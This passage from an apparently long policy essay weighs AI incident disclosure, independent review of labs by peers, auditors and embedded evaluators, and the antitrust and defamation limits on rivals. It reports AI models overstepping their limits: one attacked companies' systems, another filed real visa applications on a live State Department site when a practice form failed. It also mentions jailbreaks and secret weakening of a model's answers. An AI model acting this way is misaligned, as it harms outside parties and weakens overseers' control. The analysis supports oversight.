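With invented values of 10 for *D*, 50 for *K* and 30% for *q*, hiding the incident has an expected cost of 15, compared with 10 for disclosing it, so the company discloses it. If harsh reactions from competitors and customers raise the cost of disclosure to 20, the company hides the incident. A government could restore the incentive to disclose by doubling the penalty for concealment, which would raise the expected cost of hiding to 30.

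Some incidents are much more likely to be discovered than others. Hugging Face noticed its own break-in, so OpenAI could hardly have hidden it for long, but the companies that Anthropic's models attacked had noticed nothing. A harsh reaction would therefore do the most to discourage companies from disclosing incidents that outsiders could not have reported themselves. It might also discourage companies from searching their records, since a company can't be accused of hiding something it never found.

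There is little direct evidence that AI developers have concealed incidents, though successful concealment would leave none. Developers kept disclosing incidents after that summer's criticism. In October 2026, Anthropic revealed that a model had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website during tests in May and August. The model was supposed to fill in a practice form, but when that failed to load, it looked for the real one. Hoefer reports that Anthropic told the government itself and that the department processed none of the applications. The White House responded by demanding immediate disclosure of such incidents and help for anyone harmed. It is not known to have restricted the model.

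That response seems about right, although one mild case can't show how officials would treat a serious one. The law still requires little of developers. California officials said the Hugging Face breach did not meet the state's threshold for mandatory reporting, according to GovAI. OpenAI did notify EU authorities, but EU rules do not require an independent investigation. GovAI wants mandatory reporting to cover near misses and incidents during training and internal use, which would make disclosure depend less on a company's goodwill. Stock market listings may also help, since CNA notes that listed companies must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it matters to investors.

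A well-designed safe harbour would protect a company from liability for making a report, but leave it responsible for the harm the report describes. Victims could still sue, and a regulator could still demand repairs. This would address critics' fair concern that admitting a failure should not excuse recklessness.

When a developer discloses an incident, a rival can respond without any new law by checking its own systems for the fault, asking for details and not using the affected product until the developer has fixed it. The rival should make public accusations or demand restrictions only if the developer hid the incident, or disclosed it but didn't fix the fault.

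## Faster independent review and the limits set by antitrust law

A lab that expects an independent answer within a week has much less reason to act on its own. Developers have tried or proposed several kinds of faster review. Some require competitors to work together, and US antitrust law restricts what competitors can agree to do.

### Testing each other's models

In mid-2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own internal evaluations on the other's public models. Felstead notes that one aim was to show that competing labs could work together on safety. Both companies switched off some external filters so the testers could see how the models themselves behaved.

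Anthropic reported that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 behaved at least as well as Claude overall, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were much more willing to help with simulated misuse, such as making drugs or biological weapons. OpenAI reported that Claude was good at following a developer's instructions when a user's conflicted with them, but resisted jailbreaks less well than o3 and o4-mini. In a test of factual accuracy, Claude refused to answer up to 70% of the questions, while OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often but made more false statements.

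Each company published some results that favoured its competitor, which is mild evidence that the tests were more than marketing. In a real dispute, though, the accuser would run the tests, so the review would not be independent.

Cross-testing could settle some questions within days, such as whether Amazon's technique worked on models other than Anthropic's. It is less useful for suspicions about a model still in training, because the 2025 tests covered only released models. Tests with the filters off also can't show whether the complete product would have stopped an attacker.

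### A shared auditor

In 2023 the researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a scheme for coordinated pauses. When a model fails a test for dangerous abilities, its developer stops work on it, other developers learn of the result and pause work on similar models, and all of them resume only after meeting certain safety thresholds. In one version, each developer signs a separate contract with the same outside body, called a mutual auditor, which tests all the developers' advanced models.

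A mutual auditor could run the same tests on the accuser's model and the accused's. It could probably start at once because it would already know both companies' systems. It would also have clients other than the accuser and the accused. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI might become such an auditor, but its founders would be the three labs it would most likely have to audit.

Competitors have misused a shared safety body before. An executive at the leading maker of a boiler safety device helped draft a question to the American Society of Mechanical Engineers about a competitor's version. He was also vice-chairman of the committee responsible for answering it. The committee's chairman wrote a reply suggesting that the competitor's device was unsafe, and the leading maker's sales staff used the reply to discourage customers from buying it. In *American Society of Mechanical Engineers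 v. Hydrolevel* (1982), the US Supreme Court held the society itself liable under antitrust law. A mutual auditor for AI would need staff who don't work for any of the labs, and a rule that lets an accused lab see and answer the evidence.

### Reviewers inside the company

Embedded evaluators are outsiders who work within a lab for a long period with access similar to an employee's. They could check claims that people without that access cannot, such as whether monitoring would have caught an attacker or whether a developer was secretly weakening its model's answers. They could also work faster than a team that has to negotiate access first. METR took four weeks to go from agreed terms to a published report on the Hugging Face breach.

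A rival cannot call on these evaluators, however, and the accused lab controls much of what they can see and publish. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, attributes these limits at both Anthropic and OpenAI partly to the companies' wish to protect their intellectual property. A useful first step would be to let evaluators publish a short answer to a specific outside claim without the lab's approval. The answer could be as brief as "we checked the logs and the monitoring worked".

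Critics also question the evaluators' independence. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* points out that METR gets some funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei. It also says that Anthropic is paying Accenture $1 billion over five years to evaluate it. The METR connection is indirect and doesn't show that METR's findings are biased. A contract as large as Accenture's would give an evaluator a more direct reason to avoid upsetting its client.

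Under the White House accord, each company will also choose its own auditor by 31 December 2026. Officials met the signatories on 3 December to set dates for this and other steps, CNA reported. By the end of December, each company is to form an internal team and announce how it will stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum internal standards in place, and they aim to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then.

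The auditors may therefore start work a month before they have standards to audit against. The standards will also be internal, so an auditor could find that a lab had followed all its own rules even if a rival's complaint was that those rules were too weak. The White House did not mention a procedure for such complaints in its statement, and details of the auditors' access to models and records are not yet public.

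| Arrangement | Who chooses the reviewer? | Access | Likely speed | Best use in a dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labs test each other | Nobody, since the accuser does the testing | Public models, perhaps without some filters | Days | Repeating a jailbreak on several models |
| Mutual auditor | The labs that sign up | Their advanced models, within the contracts' limits | Days to weeks | Comparing the accuser's and the accused's models |
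| Embedded evaluators | The accused lab | Staff, records and unreleased models, with some limits | Days, if already inside | Checking monitoring and internal conduct |
| Accord auditors | The accused lab | Not yet public | Unknown | Checking a lab against its own standards |

The speeds are rough estimates, because no lab is known to have put a disputed claim about a rival through any of these arrangements.

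A government tester would avoid some of these conflicts of interest, but governments can also block a tester's access to models. The Office of the National Cyber Director reportedly made the White House request to withhold three new models, Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, from UK AISI. According to Kelly, an American official told Politico that this had been the policy for every new frontier model because the developers were American. Kelly describes the episode as the second time in a month that Anthropic had declined to submit a model.

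Both companies had released the models on 22 September, before the reports appeared. UK AISI could presumably still test the public versions as an ordinary customer, but would have lost the chance to find problems before release. Neither company had confirmed the request when Kelly wrote, and there appears to be no public account of whether UK AISI later got its usual access.

### The pacing essays and OpenAI's reply

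Amodei published his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" on 12 September 2026. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* summarises the three steps it proposes. Every frontier lab would accept embedded evaluators. Labs in democratic countries would coordinate, with an antitrust waiver allowing them to agree on limits to the rate of progress. The United States would also try to reach agreements with China, ranging from a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons to a full pause.

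Altman promised that OpenAI would accept evaluators too, writing "we will do the same", according to Hindustan Times' *AI ‘doomsday’ debate*. Two days later, in posts reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Sam Altman Warns Of Dystopian Results If AI Used To Impress Worldview* (2026), he said that labs did not need an antitrust exemption or new legislation to start earning the public's confidence. He also welcomed federal safety rules and independent auditors, and said that OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that the work is safe, before any training run that it expects to make a model much more capable.

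On 30 November Amodei published a second part, this time with five principles for a law covering frontier companies. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) and Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describe them in similar terms:

- **Risk assessments.** Companies would assess a model when they start training it and when they start using it internally, as well as before release, and would disclose serious incidents.
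- **Testing and audits.** Government agencies or licensed outsiders would test the models. Regulators could block a release, a training run or internal use if the risk was unacceptable.
- **Embedded evaluators.** Every frontier company would have to accept them.
- **A waiting period.** For an initial 60 to 90 days, a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve its successors, except for safety work. An agency could extend the period.
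- **Pacing.** Regulators could stop a company from training or deploying a model above a certain level of ability if its safeguards had not kept up. An agency such as CAISSI would set the levels, for which Amodei gave no values.

A few hours later, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, replied in *People must remain in control of the future*. They proposed limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, and said that developers should show they have adequate safeguards before passing each new threshold of ability. They wanted companies to apply the standards consistently, but conceded that interpreting them would "require some degree of judgment", without saying whose. A News reported that eight days earlier, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had asked developers to agree on which improvements in monitoring each threshold should require.

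Neither side seems to have explained what should happen when one company suspects another of breaking a commitment. Published accounts of Amodei's essays mention no complaint procedure, although a lab could presumably take its evidence to the regulator he wants, which could then order tests. OpenAI has given less detail, and according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026), it describes neither the government's role nor the consequences for companies that violate the rules. Some current promises also leave little to enforce. Amodei describes Anthropic's delay of its next model and its trial of a 14-day waiting period as experiments, not permanent commitments.

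A rival would struggle to prove a breach of the waiting period anyway. The New Indian Express points out that from outside, a data centre training its own successor looks exactly like one answering questions about recipes. It compares this with the 1963 treaty that banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water but not underground, where other countries could not detect them from a distance. A lab that suspected a competitor would have little evidence beyond leaks and the surprisingly early release of the next model. Embedded evaluators therefore matter more for checking this sort of commitment than for confirming a jailbreak, which outsiders can test themselves.

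Mowshowitz doubts that audits and risk reports would stop a company determined to get around them. He says Anthropic wrote one safety framework to satisfy a California law but keeps a separate policy that it treats as the real one. OpenAI's September call for international standards might help with part of this problem. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules*, OpenAI wants shared definitions of high-quality evidence. If labs had agreed on these before June, Amazon, Anthropic and the government might have spent less time arguing about what the bypass of Fable 5 proved.

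### Decisions and agreements under US antitrust law

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US antitrust statute, prohibits any "contract, combination … or conspiracy" that restrains trade. It doesn't cover a company that slows down entirely on its own judgement, because that company has made no agreement. Courts have also declined to find a violation merely because competitors watched one another and behaved alike.

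Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as those to fix prices, divide up customers or restrict output, as illegal *per se*, without weighing their benefits. They judge most others under the "rule of reason", by weighing whether the benefits to competition outweigh the harm. Felstead applies this distinction to the four versions of Alaga and Schuett's scheme.

| Version | What the labs do | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
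|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pause | Each decides alone, perhaps under public pressure | Little |
| Pausing agreement | They contract with one another to test, notify and pause | Considerable, since a court could treat it as an illegal restriction of output |
| Mutual auditor | Each contracts with the same auditor and pauses if any lab's model fails | Still a concern, but with a plausible case for the rule of reason |
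| Legal requirement | They pause because a law or regulation tells them to | None, if they are complying with the requirement |

Separate contracts with a shared auditor don't solve the antitrust problem, because one company's failed test would still reduce another company's output. But an independent auditor using objective tests would help the companies argue for the rule of reason, the more lenient standard. Felstead compares this with sport, where teams compete but have to agree on the size of the field and the number of players. He also suggests exploring whether the auditor could count as a standards body, since US law already applies the rule of reason to those.

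A safety motive may not protect an agreement between competitors from antitrust law. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous construction. The Supreme Court rejected the defence because it amounted to saying that competition itself was unreasonable. Labs that agreed to slow down would be making a similar argument if they defended the agreement on the grounds that competing on speed is dangerous.

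OpenAI's promise to assist a competitor shows how easily a company's own decision can become an agreement with a rival. In its charter, OpenAI says it will "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence first. OpenAI defines artificial general intelligence as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project succeeds within two years.

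Felstead says that if OpenAI only stopped competing, this might be a unilateral decision. But the other company would presumably have to accept OpenAI's help, and OpenAI says it would work out the details in case-by-case agreements. A court might see this as two competitors agreeing that one of them will stop producing. The charter doesn't define which projects are safe enough to qualify or how close to building AGI they must be, so OpenAI would have to judge a rival's safety, as it would under its clause on lowering safeguards.

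The same distinction applies to the responses labs have already used. A supplier can usually decide by itself to stop selling to a competitor, though a monopolist has less freedom. If three labs agreed to cut off a fourth, a court could treat this as a group boycott, and some boycotts are illegal *per se*. A majority vote among labs on whether to restrict a rival would probably prevent many mistaken decisions, but the vote would look like an agreement among competitors to act against another.

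### *Buist v. Anthropic*

The first known antitrust test of the pacing proposals began on 18 September 2026, when four consumers filed a class action in a federal court in northern California against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, the SpaceX business that makes Grok. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the plaintiffs accuse the companies of agreeing to slow the improvement of competing products. They want an injunction and treble damages (three times their losses). Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) describes the alleged victims as paid subscribers.

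The consumer plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, not leaked emails or secret witnesses. They say the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public. The day after Altman's post, OpenAI's policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. Amodei had written that certain safety conversations would need a narrow waiver, and the plaintiffs say none exists. They treat his remark as proof that the companies understood the legal risk, and Altman's refusal to wait for an exemption as proof of intent.

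Lehane's statement seems the most useful to the plaintiffs because it concerns direct contact between competitors, but much depends on whether they exchanged safety methods or agreed how quickly to release models. Altman's statement is more ambiguous. Infobae's *Sam Altman dice que hay dos formas de que la IA termine* (2026) interprets it to mean that a lab can begin alone, which would need no exemption. Infobae also cites a Wired report that OpenAI had asked lawmakers whether a coordinated pause would break antitrust law. The plaintiffs could use this too, although a company trying to obey the law would ask the same question.

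Later events fit separate decisions better than a joint plan. OpenAI paused its most capable models in September, while Anthropic postponed training its next model from November to January. OpenAI also complained that its pause had hurt it competitively, which would be odd if its main rivals had agreed to slow down at the same time. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers were harmed, which means estimating how good the models would otherwise have been.

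The plaintiffs do not claim that the companies invented their safety concerns. If the court found an agreement to restrict output and applied the *per se* rule, sincere concern would not be a defence. As of early December, no formal answer from the defendants or ruling on the claims appears to have been reported, so the allegations are best treated as untested. The suit may still discourage cooperation. Felstead warned in 2025 that the possibility of antitrust action could deter labs from working together on safety, even if their fears of it were poorly founded.

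### The legal risk of a false accusation

A lab that accuses a rival on its own avoids the antitrust risk of an agreement with other labs, but the rival may sue for defamation if the accusation is false. In the United States, defamation generally requires a false statement of fact that damages someone's reputation. A prominent company would often also have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the accuser knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was true. English law is harder on the accuser, who has to prove that the statement was true or establish another defence. A company suing in England must show that the statement caused, or is likely to cause, serious financial loss.

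Competitors face an extra risk under the Lanham Act, a US federal law that lets a company sue over false claims about its products in a competitor's advertising or promotion. The company generally doesn't have to prove that the competitor knew the claims were false. A claim about a jailbreak might not count as promotion in a technical paper, but it probably would in a sales presentation.

A lab is safer if it separates facts from judgements. When Boaz Barak called xAI's handling of safety irresponsible, he was giving an opinion about the missing system card, which anyone could check. A lab that says a rival's model gives working instructions for a weapon is making a factual claim and needs test records to support it.

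The legal risk of a mistaken warning doesn't closely match the harm it can do. A warning sent only to the accused company does the least harm if it is wrong, and it is not defamation because nobody else receives it. But US law also strongly protects honest requests for government action, even from companies that hope to hurt a competitor. Amazon's private report came a day before Fable 5 went offline worldwide, yet Amazon might have taken a greater legal risk by publishing the same claims in a blog post.

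That protection also covers companies that petition the government together, unless the petition is a sham. Several labs could therefore jointly ask CAISSI to examine a rival's model, but an agreement to boycott the rival in the meantime would be judged separately.

### Reviewing together and deciding separately

A lab faces the least antitrust risk when it acts alone, but it is then more likely to be wrong because of its own interests and the unilateralist's curse. Examining the evidence together provides most of the gain in accuracy, and labs can often do this without agreeing on a response, which is the source of most of the antitrust risk.

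Suppose one lab reports a serious jailbreak in another's model to a mutual auditor. The auditor tests the jailbreak on both companies' models and several others, gives the accused lab a few days to respond, and publishes its findings. No lab has promised to pause, stop selling or stay silent, so each decides for itself what to do. This arrangement leaves out the part of Alaga and Schuett's scheme that worried Felstead most. If several labs then stop using the faulty product, they have a good explanation other than a secret agreement, which is that they all read the same report.

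Some antitrust risk would remain. Felstead lists sharing competitively sensitive information as a separate concern, so the auditor should keep the labs' product plans and training methods confidential. It should also accept small developers on the same terms as large ones. The labs could ask the Justice Department for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it currently intends to challenge a plan. In 2020 the federal antitrust agencies promised to answer such requests within seven days for projects responding to Covid-19, so they can respond quickly if they choose to. A letter would not stop states or consumers from suing.

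An auditor of this kind could not make a company withdraw a dangerous model. Diario TI reports that Amodei considers self-regulation inadequate because a single company that ignored the rules could endanger the public. A law would give a regulator the power to force a withdrawal. It would also protect companies that pause because the law requires them to, as Felstead's fourth version shows.

Opponents of Amodei's plan think a law would complete a cartel. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) argues that Anthropic accepted evaluators voluntarily and then asked governments to impose them on its competitors, a classic way to raise rivals' costs. Amodei's proposal would exempt smaller companies, which answers part of the objection, but a new company would face the costs as soon as it caught up. The objection is stronger against limits on the pace of progress,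 which could protect the leaders' position, than against a duty to let a neutral body check a specific safety claim. That duty would also require Anthropic to open its own records.

Even a good auditor would be too slow to respond to an attack already under way. If one lab sees a rival's AI agents breaking into other companies, it has to warn the rival, the victims and the government within hours. Antitrust law is hardly an obstacle to these warnings, because the lab can send them without making any agreement with a competitor.
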